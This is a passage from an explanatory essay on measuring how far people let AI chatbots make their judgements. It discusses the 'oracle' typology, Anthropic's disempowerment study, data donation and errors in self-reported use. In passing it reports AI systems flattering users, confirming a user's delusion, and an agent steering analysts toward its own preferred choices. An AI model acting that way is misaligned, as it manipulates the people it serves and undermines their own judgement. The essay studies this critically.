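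But the same company published the figures that undercut its headline, in files anyone can download. Commercial interest seems to have affected the article more than the data. It could still affect which data are available, because OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to count and when to stop. Neither has an obvious reason to publish a figure suggesting that its customers are losing control of their decisions.

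## The case for classifying which judgements people hand over

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto released *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how Anthropic's customers might lose control of their decisions. They classified 1.5 million Claude conversations by how far users let the AI shape their beliefs, values and actions. In September, *LLMs as Oracles*, by researchers at Stanford and Oxford, applied a similar method to everyday personal questions. Both papers focus more on what people hand over to AI than on how long they spend with it.

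Suppose a nurse and an engineer each receive a job offer. The nurse spends an hour with a chatbot, listing what she would give up by moving and checking her guesses about the commute, and then decides to stay in her current job. The engineer types "Should I take it?", reads the answer in a minute and accepts the offer. Only the engineer let AI decide, even though the nurse used it for sixty times as long.

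Researchers usually test for over-reliance by giving people wrong advice and seeing whether they follow it. That test needs a known right answer, and there isn't one for whether a person should change jobs or leave a partner. *LLMs as Oracles* therefore looks at how people word their requests, in particular whether they ask for help in judging or for the judgement itself.

They also have a theory of why the wording matters. People have always consulted oracles, astrologers and coins, and the researchers argue these helped mainly because the answer was vague or arbitrary. Someone who tosses a coin and is disappointed by heads has learned that they wanted tails. A chatbot gives a specific, confident answer that often agrees with the person, so it leaves them less to work out. The theory is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge they did not measure any harm from such answers.

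The amount of use still matters, because someone can ask for a verdict in a larger share of their questions while asking for fewer verdicts overall. A person might ask 100 personal questions a month and ask for a verdict in 40 of them. If they later ask only 40 questions and ask for a verdict in 30, the share rises from 40% to 75% while the number of verdicts falls by a quarter.

### Four pairs of requests

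*LLMs as Oracles* sorts personal questions into four tasks, two about the user's beliefs and two about the user's actions. Each task has an "oracle" role, in which the AI system supplies the judgement, and an alternative role, in which it gives the user something to judge with.

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
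| Judging what is right | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

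In this typology, the woman's question about apologising to her brother counts as a Decision-maker request. OpenAI would label both this and a Strategist request "asking", so the typology better shows who is making the judgement.

The separation is least convincing for writing requests. Someone who types "Write a text telling her I can't make it" has already decided not to go and is handing over only the wording. The typology also gives every request the same weight, so asking for an evening plan counts as much as asking whether to resign.

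The researchers were cautious in other ways. They left out messages in which a person only describes a feeling or a situation, even though many of these people probably hope for advice. They also excluded factual questions, creative writing, translation and tasks for agents.

### How well the classifier agrees with people

An LLM classifier assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to a ninth category for everything else. To check it, two expert annotators independently labelled 219 messages. Some of their agreement would be luck, since even people who labelled at random would sometimes choose the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

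kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa was 0.67. With nine categories, chance agreement is about 11%, so this corresponds to giving the same label to about 71% of the messages:

(0.71 − 0.11) ÷ (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.67

This is substantial agreement by the usual convention, though the two experts disagreed about nearly three messages in ten. The classifier's kappa was 0.71 with one annotator and 0.65 with the other, so it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

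Some of these disagreements don't affect the oracle share. If one annotator labels "Should I text her, and what should I write?" as Decision-maker and the other as Ghost-writer, both have counted an oracle request. Confusing a Decision-maker with a Strategist does change the share, but a single kappa for all nine categories doesn't show how often that happened. Agreement also depends on which language model does the classifying. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, its kappa with one annotator was only 0.56.

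### What people ask for

The researchers first applied the classifier to two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains conversations people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party service between February 2023 and May 2024. After filtering for English and for anything personal or subjective, the researchers had 60,376 prompts. ThoughtTrace, from 2026, has 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people. The classifier labelled 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts as personal questions of the kinds in the table.

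In both collections, more than 90% of questions about beliefs (what something meant or whether it was right) were oracle requests, which ask for a judgement. Requests about actions were more evenly split. About 45% of those about choosing what to do asked for a decision, and 52% to 56% of those about writing asked for the text itself.

The 90% figure may partly reflect how people talk. "Was I wrong?" is an ordinary thing to ask a friend, and someone who asks it may want a conversation more than a ruling. The researchers' experiment gives this reading some support. In it, 520 people discussed a real decision with an AI system or with what they believed was another person. In their first messages, 30% of those talking to AI and 26% of those who thought they were talking to a person made an oracle request, a difference that was not statistically significant.

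The gap appeared later in the conversation. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of all messages to the AI system, compared with 11.1% of all messages to the supposed person. People may ask more of a machine once they see how readily it answers. But the "person" was also a language model playing a human, and its replies may have prompted fewer requests for a verdict.

### How data donation works

WildChat is poorly suited to measuring change over time, as Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation, so comparing one month with another mostly means comparing different people. Users also knew their conversations would be shared, which may have affected what they typed.

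Data donation largely avoids both problems, and the histories often cover several years. The European Union's data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT users can request an export in their settings. According to the instructions in *GPTFootprint* (2025), they then receive an email with a link to download a folder that includes a file of all their conversations. Asking for the full export, as *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) did with 36 undergraduates, keeps people from sharing only the chats that reflect well on them.

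Research teams differ in how much of participants' chat history they see. Karnam and colleagues collected the conversations themselves, about 825,000 exchanges from 300 people, and promised to delete them within three years. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), participants could remove sensitive passages before submitting their chats. The tool built for *LLMs as Oracles* classified each donor's messages and produced a file with only the labels, which the donor sent to the researchers. In *GPTFootprint*, participants ran a short program that counted their queries and reported only the totals.

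More privacy makes the data harder to reuse. Researchers who hold only labels can't apply a better classifier to the same messages later unless the donors come back. Strict anonymity can also prevent donors from having their data deleted. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned that nobody could delete a history on request, because the researchers kept no record of whose it was.

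Donation is also a lot to ask of people. Of the 2,884 ChatGPT users eligible for a study described in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 completed it and donated their chat history. Those who agree to donate may not be typical users.

Karnam and colleagues used full conversations to measure whether the user or ChatGPT set the direction, which requests alone would not show. In 18.3% of exchanges the user followed a direction that ChatGPT had proposed, and in another 24.6% the user ignored one, so people took up about 43% of its suggestions. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period. Some of that rise probably came from ChatGPT making more suggestions, and some may have come from longer conversations, which give people more chances to accept one. Many of the suggestions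 may have been trivial, such as an offer to put an answer in a table. Still, deciding what to ask next is a judgement too, and the oracle typology doesn't count it.

### A trend over sixteen quarters

*LLMs as Oracles* uses labels that 52 Americans donated for 140,834 messages they sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The oracle share of personal questions, calculated for each three-month period, rose over time (correlation 0.80). Interpreter requests rose most steadily (0.92), followed by Decision-maker requests (0.72), while Strategist requests fell (−0.63).

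The correlation of 0.80 describes only sixteen quarterly points, so it is weaker evidence than the number of messages might suggest. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. A share that rose from 50% to 52% in even steps would have a correlation of almost 1. Even if the sixteen quarters were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.93.

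The quarters are unlikely to be independent, because many of the same people appear in one after another. If someone goes through a divorce and asks for verdicts for six months, two neighbouring quarters will both be high. Let *a* be the part of one quarter's deviation from the trend that carries over into the next. Then, roughly:

effective number of quarters ≈ 16 × (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 + *a*)

If half of each quarter's deviation carries over to the next, the sixteen quarters provide about as much information as five independent ones. With five points, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a correlation of 0.80 would not be significant.

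The early quarters also contain very little data. The first has 82 messages from 3 people and the last has 23,714 from all 52, yet the correlation weights them equally. Oracle requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0% of all messages, including those that were not personal questions, but the 7.3% is only six messages. The correlation for this share is 0.42, which is not statistically significant.

The share of requests that ask for a verdict could rise because the mix of donors changes. If people who started using chatbots in 2025 ask for more verdicts than those who started in 2022, the share goes up as the newer users join, even if nobody's habits change.

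The last two years of data are better, because the researchers had enough messages to examine work and relationships separately. For each role, they estimated how much the odds of a message being of that type changed per year:

| Role | Work and learning | Relationships and social life |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | × 1.49 | × 1.31 |
| Decision-maker | × 1.35 | × 0.93 (not significant) |
| Ghost-writer | × 0.80 | × 0.41 |

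People increasingly asked whether something was right or fair, both at work and in relationships. They increasingly asked for decisions at work but not about relationships, and they asked for ready-made text much less often in both areas. The fall in ghost-writing fits OpenAI's figures, in which writing dropped from a third of ChatGPT messages to about a fifth. These estimates are less certain than they appear, because 52 people wrote all the messages and one person's messages tend to be alike. But they suggest that people are handing over some kinds of judgement more often and others less often, which a single oracle share would hide.

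Changes in the AI systems could cause part of any rise in the oracle share. The researchers also analysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the one that did neither. The differences are small, but the researchers had assigned the chatbots at random, so the chatbots' behaviour must have caused them. A company could therefore raise or lower the oracle share by changing its model.

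### Asking for a judgement and following it

The typology records what people ask for, but some of them will ignore the answer. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reserves the word "delegation" for cases where someone adopts an AI system's recommendation or interpretation in a consequential decision with little checking or thought of their own. The paper argues that existing studies do not yet establish that delegation in this sense is widespread.

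Experiments give mixed results on whether people follow the advice they ask for. In the 520-person experiment, participants who made at least one oracle request changed their minds more during the conversation than those who made none, but they may have asked for a verdict because they were less sure to begin with. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people considered a decision about donating money with a chatbot, with another participant or alone. They rated the chatbot's advice more highly than the human's, but neither changed what they did.

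AI can also influence people who haven't asked for its advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they were free to leave unanswered. The AI advice was always wrong. When it was available, people almost always answered, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. A classifier that reads only people's requests would miss everyone who saw the advice without asking for it, as happens with AI summaries on search pages.

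Leaving out agents is a bigger gap, and it will grow as people use them more. When the woman had an agent choose and pay for her flight, she handed over more than she did by asking about her brother, but the typology has no category for the flight request. Agents can also settle questions within a task that their users think of as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use an AI coding agent to analyse a dataset and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

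An analyst in that position may never ask the agent to decide, but may simply agree when the agent argues for one method while writing the code. To detect this in ordinary use, researchers would have to classify the choices made during a task as well as the request that started it. They would also need some idea of what the analyst would have chosen alone, which the coin flip provided here but a log of ordinary work would not.

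### Severe cases in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines the AI system's replies as well as the user's requests, and uses a much stricter standard. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. An interaction with AI is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

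Anthropic illustrates the three kinds of distortion with a person deciding whether to quit their job. Claude might distort their beliefs by giving them a false idea of how well they would suit other work. It might distort their value judgements by leading them to put pay and job titles ahead of the creative work they actually care about. Or it might distort their actions by drafting a cover letter that they send unchanged, even though it stresses qualifications they aren't confident in.

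A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, since it doesn't record what the person really values. The researchers therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls which medicines a patient can get and shapes how the patient understands the illness. So the potential is always there, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest.

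The sample covered one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000 of the 1.5 million. A larger model then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on all three kinds of potential:

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
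| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For beliefs, "severe" includes cases where the AI system confirms a user's delusion, such as that the government is plotting against them. For value judgements, it means the user systematically leaves moral questions to the system. For actions, it means the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

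That last definition may explain why distorted actions are the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the other two. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so someone who asks Claude to run their career in one chat and their marriage in another would look like two people with more limited problems.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of the sample, so the overall rates depend as much on what people use Claude for as on how they use it for personal matters.

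The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users regretting a message that Claude had written and they had sent. They found signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600 conversations, signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100, and no signs of distorted value judgements. They regard these rates as a lower bound, which is reasonable because people who regret taking Claude's advice have little reason to come back and say so, and people with false beliefs don't know they have them.

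### How far to trust rates this low

With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error hardly matters, but classification error still does. The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with a person's for 50 conversations on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That is good agreement for a subjective task, but 50 conversations are far too few to reveal a rare error.

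A rate of 1 in 1,300 amounts to about 1,140 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. If the larger model wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of the 110,000 conversations it saw, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. In a test, the small model made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise estimates. The figures suggest that severe cases are rare but occur every day, given how many people use chatbots.

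### The rise in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and November 2025. The proportion with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm increased that summer and then declined.

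The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute it to these models, partly because it happened over several months instead of all at once when they came out. The researchers also found that people had begun to discuss riskier topics, but the rates rose within those topics too, so the change in topics can't be the whole explanation.

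The people who give ratings, or their reasons for doing so, may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 400 in which Claude failed at a task and 50 others with disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the failures and nothing else changes, users will rate only 800 conversations, and the share with disempowerment potential will rise from 5% to 6.25%. Software conversations did become a smaller part of the rated sample, as would happen if coding failures had become less common. Users also gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, so the people who rate conversations may not represent those who have them.

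Signs that users were in distress or crisis increased too. The researchers think it unlikely that people's lives had become so much harder within a year. Users may have grown more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or people in difficulty may have become more likely to leave a rating. The researchers conclude that several causes probably contributed and that they can't separate the effects.

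Greater openness is less of a problem for the main trend in *LLMs as Oracles*. If people bring more of their personal lives to a chatbot, they will probably ask more often both for verdicts (oracle requests) and for help in judging. The number of oracle requests would rise, but they would not necessarily make up a larger share of personal questions.

### Why the two sets of rates differ

In the most recent quarter, 13% of the donated messages were oracle requests. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe category, appeared in 0.08% of Claude conversations, a rate about 170 times lower. These figures are compatible because the first counts ordinary requests for a judgement, while the second counts cases in which AI may have largely displaced the person's own judgement.

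Including the mild and moderate cases closes most of the gap. Added up across levels, Anthropic's figures show that about 3.0% of conversations had at least mild potential to distort actions, 2.2% to distort beliefs and 2.0% to distort value judgements. Some conversations had more than one kind, so the total is between 3.0% and 7.1%, or roughly a quarter to a half of the 13%.

The remaining difference could easily come from who was in each sample and what the researchers counted. The donors had to be regular users of AI for personal matters, whereas the Claude conversations were a random sample that included a lot of programming. *LLMs as Oracles* counts messages, and *Who's in Charge?* counts whole conversations. The two papers also classify some requests differently. "Write a text telling her I can't make it" is an oracle request in the typology, but *Who's in Charge?* would probably rate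 it as having no disempowerment potential, because Claude would only be helping with a low-stakes task.

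## Whether people can report their own AI use

Surveys, time diaries and phone prompts work only if people know how much they use AI and are willing to say so. Researchers who work with logs doubt both, largely because of studies in which media researchers compared people's reports of their phone and social media use with records of that use.

### What media researchers found

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 results from earlier research on digital media use. Of these, 66 compared people's reports of their use with logs. The pooled correlation was 0.38, so the reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the logs. The other 40 results compared questionnaires about problematic use with logs, and their pooled correlation was lower, at 0.25.

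Averages were often wrong too. In 49 comparisons, the average report came within 5% of the logged average only three times. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23. Purely random errors would have produced many more close matches. Even if their standard deviation were as large as the average itself, the reported average in a study of 159 people, the median size here, would fall within 5% of the logged average nearly half the time. People in most of these studies must therefore have tended to err in one direction, but that direction differed between studies, so no single correction would work for all of them.

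*Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* (Boyle, Baez and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and extreme case, Junco's study of college students. The students reported spending an average of 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their computers logged 26. The study had only 49 students. The software also didn't cover phones or tablets, so any phone time they included in their answers would look like exaggeration.

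Boyle and colleagues tracked 320 new students for two weeks on phones, tablets and computers. More students overestimated their use than underestimated it, and large errors became more likely with each additional platform a student reported using. Some students reported using platforms on which they had no logged time. For example, 289 said they had used Facebook, but only 206 had any logged time on it. For Instagram, which nearly everyone used, the numbers were 304 and 301. The iPhone records covered only apps, so they would have missed Facebook use in a browser. Even so, the contrast suggests that survey answers may be accurate for ChatGPT but inflated for chatbots that people seldom open.

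Reports can also be right on average. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, studied 495 American adolescents, aged about 14, whose Android phones recorded their app use for three weeks. Afterwards, the adolescents reported averaging 1.63 hours a day on social media during those weeks, while their phones had logged an average of 1.64 hours.

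Individual answers were much less accurate. The correlation between reported and logged time was 0.64 for social media and 0.45 for total screen time. When the adolescents instead described a typical day over the past year, 22% overstated their logged social media time by at least half an hour and 31% understated it by at least that much. These errors mostly cancelled out, so researchers could use such reports to estimate a national average, but they would often be wrong about which adolescents used social media most.

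### Where the errors come from

Forgetting is the most obvious source of error. When the adolescents were asked about the past year instead of the past three weeks, the correlation between their answers and their logs fell from 0.64 to 0.50 for social media and from 0.45 to 0.18 for total screen time. But the logs covered only three weeks, so someone whose habits had changed during the year could remember it perfectly and still give an answer that differed from the logs.

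Most people don't remember every occasion. They estimate from habit, or from what they think people like them do. Boyle and colleagues suggest that students may overestimate their time on platforms that the media portray as popular with the young. Estimating from habit is especially risky when researchers multiply two estimates, as the labour economists do with days of AI use and time per day. If a woman used a chatbot for 20 minutes on each of four days but reports her usual five days of 30 minutes, the economists will record 150 minutes instead of 80.

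People have trouble adding up use that comes in short, scattered bursts. Parry and colleagues point out that people often use several media at once, or pick up a phone briefly while doing something else. In the studies they reviewed, people tended to overstate how long they used media but understate how many times, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If the same is true of AI, surveys will overstate the minutes people spend with it and understate the number of decisions it plays a part in.

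People who don't know that a product contains AI will fail to report using it, however good their memory is. A man might read the summary above his search results, accept the reply his email program suggests and follow the route his navigation app picks, then honestly report that he didn't use AI that day. He would have given the same answer if a researcher had asked him at the time. Companies can increase this error by adding AI to products people already use, even if people's habits don't change.

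Some surveys avoid numbers by offering answers such as "sometimes" and "often", but people mean very different amounts by these words. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, compared 103 people's answers about TikTok with their TikTok records. The correlation between their answers and the number of videos delivered to them was 0.55, higher than the average in the studies of other media. Yet one person who answered "sometimes" had received 99 videos in the past month, and another had received 19,526.

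Self-reports may be better for comparing one person's days than for comparing people. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated each day's use of three apps on a five-point scale. The ratings' correlations with logged time were 0.36 to 0.58 between people and 0.77 to 0.95 between one person's days. People can apparently tell their own heavy days from their light ones, even if they differ on what counts as heavy. This is encouraging for researchers who follow the same people over time, although the Dutch pupils who estimated their minutes on social media six times a day did far worse at telling one hour from another.

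### Shame and pressure

People also adjust their answers to look good, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. In the University of Chicago paper *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas looked for this bias among the university's undergraduates. About 60% said they used AI themselves, while about 90% said their peers did. In a second survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

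In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas estimates that about 90% of students actually used AI, but acknowledges that the researchers had no usage records to check this against. If he is right, about one in three students who used AI denied it, even though the survey was anonymous.

According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of the 338 respondents believed that the average student uses AI. This is weaker evidence of lying than it seems. If 60% of students use AI, the average student uses it, and everyone who knows the campus well should say so. The figure could therefore be 90% or even 100% without anyone having lied.

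Asked how many days a week they use AI, students most commonly answered zero to one for themselves, while their median answer for other students was four to five. Students may underreport their own use out of shame. They may also overestimate how much others use AI, just as they often overestimate how much their peers drink, a comparison The Hechinger Report makes. This could happen because students notice ChatGPT open on a laptop in a lecture but don't see a classmate writing an essay at home without it.

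The same bias can also make people overstate their use. Imas expects this from employees whose managers want them to use AI. A national survey could therefore include students who hide their use and office workers who exaggerate it, and the two errors might partly cancel out.

Survey researchers have ways to make honest answers easier. In one version of *randomised response*, each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No single "yes" then reveals anything, but the researcher can still work out the total:

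share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 80% say yes, the true share is 60%. With 1,000 respondents, the method increases the margin of error from about 3 points to 5. Imas doubts that it helps much when people don't want to admit something to themselves. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such remedies, also warns that they can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. For example, a coin flip might make a student think that using ChatGPT is something to hide.

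### Reported and logged AI use

Few researchers have compared reported AI use with logs directly. In the study of up to 90 days of Chrome history, the correlation between the two was 0.33, slightly below the average for other media. Not all of the disagreement comes from the reports. A student who mainly uses ChatGPT's phone app could correctly report heavy use and have almost none in Chrome. If the errors in the reports and the logs are unrelated, then:

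correlation between reports and logs = correlation of reports with true use × correlation of logs with true use

If the logs were perfect, the reports would correlate with true use at 0.33. If the logs missed so much that they correlated with true use at only 0.5, the reports would correlate with it at 0.66 and be the better measure.

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 24 survey responses from people who agreed to donate their ChatGPT histories with 24 donated histories. Reported use roughly matched logged use. Sessions per day and minutes per session were similar in the two groups, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week.

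The survey answers and the chat histories agreed much less on what people did with ChatGPT. The share of people who typically wrote paragraph-length prompts was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the histories, where one-line prompts were far more common. Survey respondents typically named two broad kinds of task, whereas the histories contained four. The survey answers were especially likely to omit coding and translation.

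Voncken did not link the two sets of data, so the thesis can't show whether any particular person was accurate. With groups this small, two percentages near 50% can differ by up to 28 points by chance. The gaps in prompt length are probably too large to be due to chance, but there could be a sizeable error in the amounts despite their agreement.

The 52 donors in *LLMs as Oracles* had even more trouble describing how they used AI. Before seeing any analysis, they ranked the roles they used it for, such as making a decision or editing a draft. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent role. With eight roles to choose from, random guessing would have given six or seven correct answers.

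Donors also tended to overestimate how often they used AI in roles that leave the judgement to the person, and to underestimate the roles that hand it over. They ranked "decision-maker" fourth, but it was the most common role in their messages. They ranked "deliberator", which leaves the judgement to the person, second, but it was second to last in their messages. When a donor's top three included a role that leaves the judgement to the person, that role was among the three least common in their messages 40% of the time, compared with 12% for roles that hand the judgement over.

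Some of the mismatch could come from the method. The LLM classifier that labelled the messages disagrees with human experts fairly often, so it may have reversed the order of two roles that were about equally common. The method also counted messages, while people may remember occasions. Someone who spent an evening weighing up a job offer with ChatGPT and also asked it ten quick questions about what to cook might well remember the job offer discussion best. But neither explanation easily explains why one role falls from second place to second to last.

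After seeing the results, 51 of the 52 donors accepted them as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Their acceptance only weakly supports the classifier, because people may defer to a chart about themselves as they do to a chatbot. The surprise is more informative, since it suggests that many had not been hiding their AI use in the first survey.

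These results are a problem for studies that measure AI's role in decisions by asking people about it. People may know roughly how long they spend with a chatbot but be wrong about what they ask it to do. Researchers could use phone prompts to ask about one recent choice, which might work better than asking people to rank their uses over several years, but nobody seems to have tested this.

People also misjudge how often they would turn to AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, one group said which of a set of simple tasks they would prefer to do with AI, and another group did the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of the tasks, while the second used it for 47%. For the easiest tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Almost nobody in the first group wanted help adding 27 and 56, but many people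 in the second group used the chatbot for it.

This experiment tested whether people could predict their AI use, not whether they could remember it. Someone who has just asked a chatbot to add two numbers may remember doing so clearly. People may also have used the chatbot more than they would at home because it was at hand. Still, people who answer a survey based on what they think they normally do could leave out trivial uses for the same reason that the first group failed to predict them.

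In the second experiment, people expected tasks to take an average of 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. Their estimates for doing the tasks alone were about right. If people remember AI as being as quick as they expected, they will understate the time they spend with it. Junco's students overstated their time on Facebook, so a correction based on social media might adjust estimates of AI use in the wrong direction.

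### Random error, constant bias and drifting bias

How much damage these errors do depends on whether they are random, constant or changing. Suppose five people use AI for between 10 and 50 minutes a day:

| Person | True minutes | Reports with random error | Reports with constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 100 |
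| Average | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Correlation with true minutes | | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Random errors in people's reports make it hard to tell who uses AI most, but they approximately cancel in the average, and more closely in larger samples. A national average can therefore be accurate even when the correlation between reports and logs is 0.33.

Random error does far more harm to research on individuals. If AI use and loneliness had a true correlation of 0.30, researchers using reports like those in the table would observe a correlation of only about 0.09. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need nearly 1,000 people instead of 85. This partly explains why psychologists worry more than official statisticians do about low correlations between reported and actual use.

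With constant bias, everyone in the table reports twice their true use, so the correlation is perfect even though the average is double what it should be. Parry and colleagues found a real case that comes close, in which 45 people reported an average of 73 minutes when the logged average was 4. The correlation was 0.87, so a researcher who checked only the correlation would have thought the reports excellent.

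Researchers can still measure a trend from biased reports if the bias is constant and they know what kind it is. Suppose true use rises from 30 to 36 minutes, an increase of 20%. If everyone reports double their true use, reported use rises from 60 to 72 minutes. The percentage increase is correct, but the increase in minutes is twice the true one. If everyone instead adds 30 minutes, reported use rises from 60 to 66 minutes. The increase in minutes is then correct, but the percentage increase is half the true one.

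Drifting bias can ruin the trend altogether. The next table shows the same true rise of 20% under different assumptions about what people report:

| | First survey | Later survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minutes | 30 | 36 | +20% |
| Everyone reports double | 60 | 72 | +20% |
| Stigma fades, and people report 60% of their use, then 90% | 18 | 32.4 | +80% |
| AI spreads inside other products, and people recognise 80% of their use, then 60% | 24 | 21.6 | −10% |

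Both kinds of drift are plausible. Imas expects "AI shaming" among students to fade as universities settle on rules, much as nobody is now ashamed of using a calculator. Companies also keep adding AI to search pages, phones and email. These changes would push reported use in opposite directions, and survey answers alone wouldn't show how large either effect was. People's idea of what counts as AI can shift too, as it probably did after ChatGPT's release.

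Drift in self-reporting is less of a threat to findings about large, fast changes. The labour economists' estimate of the share of American work hours spent with generative AI rose by about two-fifths in nine months. For changed reporting to explain the whole increase, workers would have had to go from reporting about 70% of their AI time to reporting nearly all of it. That is hard to believe in nine months, especially as browser logs also show AI use growing. But the mediation share is meant to track slow changes over ten or twenty years, and honesty or awareness could easily shift that much in that time.

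### What logs miss and only people know

The comparison of the American adolescents' reports with their phone logs also shows how a log can make people seem to exaggerate more than they do. The adolescents reported 2.48 hours of gaming a day during the three weeks, almost five times the 0.52 hours their phones logged, and the correlation was close to zero. Consoles and computers could explain most of the gap, because the adolescents said that only about a third of their gaming, or about 0.83 hours a day, took place on phones.

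Logs of AI use have similar flaws. Blank and colleagues had records for each household computer, which don't show whether a parent or a teenager was typing. Parry and colleagues note that some tracking software counts apps running in the background as active use. People can also refuse to take part, and Griffiths and colleagues cite studies in which only 13% to 35% of participants supplied their phone records. Logs can also become less complete over time as people switch to AI tools that the tracker doesn't cover.

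Parry and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems but still recommend logs over self-reports in almost all cases. The recommendation is sound for measuring minutes spent in a phone app. It is less convincing for decisions, because even a complete log can leave out what matters about them.

Suppose two women ask a chatbot whether to apologise to a brother, receive the same advice and follow it. One had already decided what to do and wanted reassurance, while the other had no view until she read the answer. Their chat logs could be identical, so a researcher would have to ask them to find out which one had let AI decide.

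The donors reported things that a count of their messages could not have shown. One said they tend to have AI make decisions for them when they are under stress, and prefer to work things out for themselves once life returns to normal. Another asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Of the 52 donors, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

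People can say whether a choice felt like their own, but the feeling may be wrong. In the experiment where a coin flip determined which method an AI agent favoured, an analyst convinced by the agent's argument could sincerely have reported choosing the method. The analyst would have had no way of knowing that the agent would have argued for the other method if the coin had landed differently.

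## What to count, and what to divide it by

Even with complete logs and perfectly accurate self-reports, researchers would have to decide which software counts as AI and what total to divide by. These choices can change the result more than any reporting error. People in Britain spend far more time in social media apps than in the ChatGPT app, so researchers with the same data could publish very different figures depending on whether they count social media's ranked feeds as AI.

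### Feeds, summaries and suggested replies

The narrowest count includes only chatbots and agents, which people know are AI when they open them. A wider count adds text that a language model writes inside another product, such as the summary above search results or a suggested reply to an email. The widest also includes software that ranks or predicts, such as news feeds, film recommendations and navigation apps.

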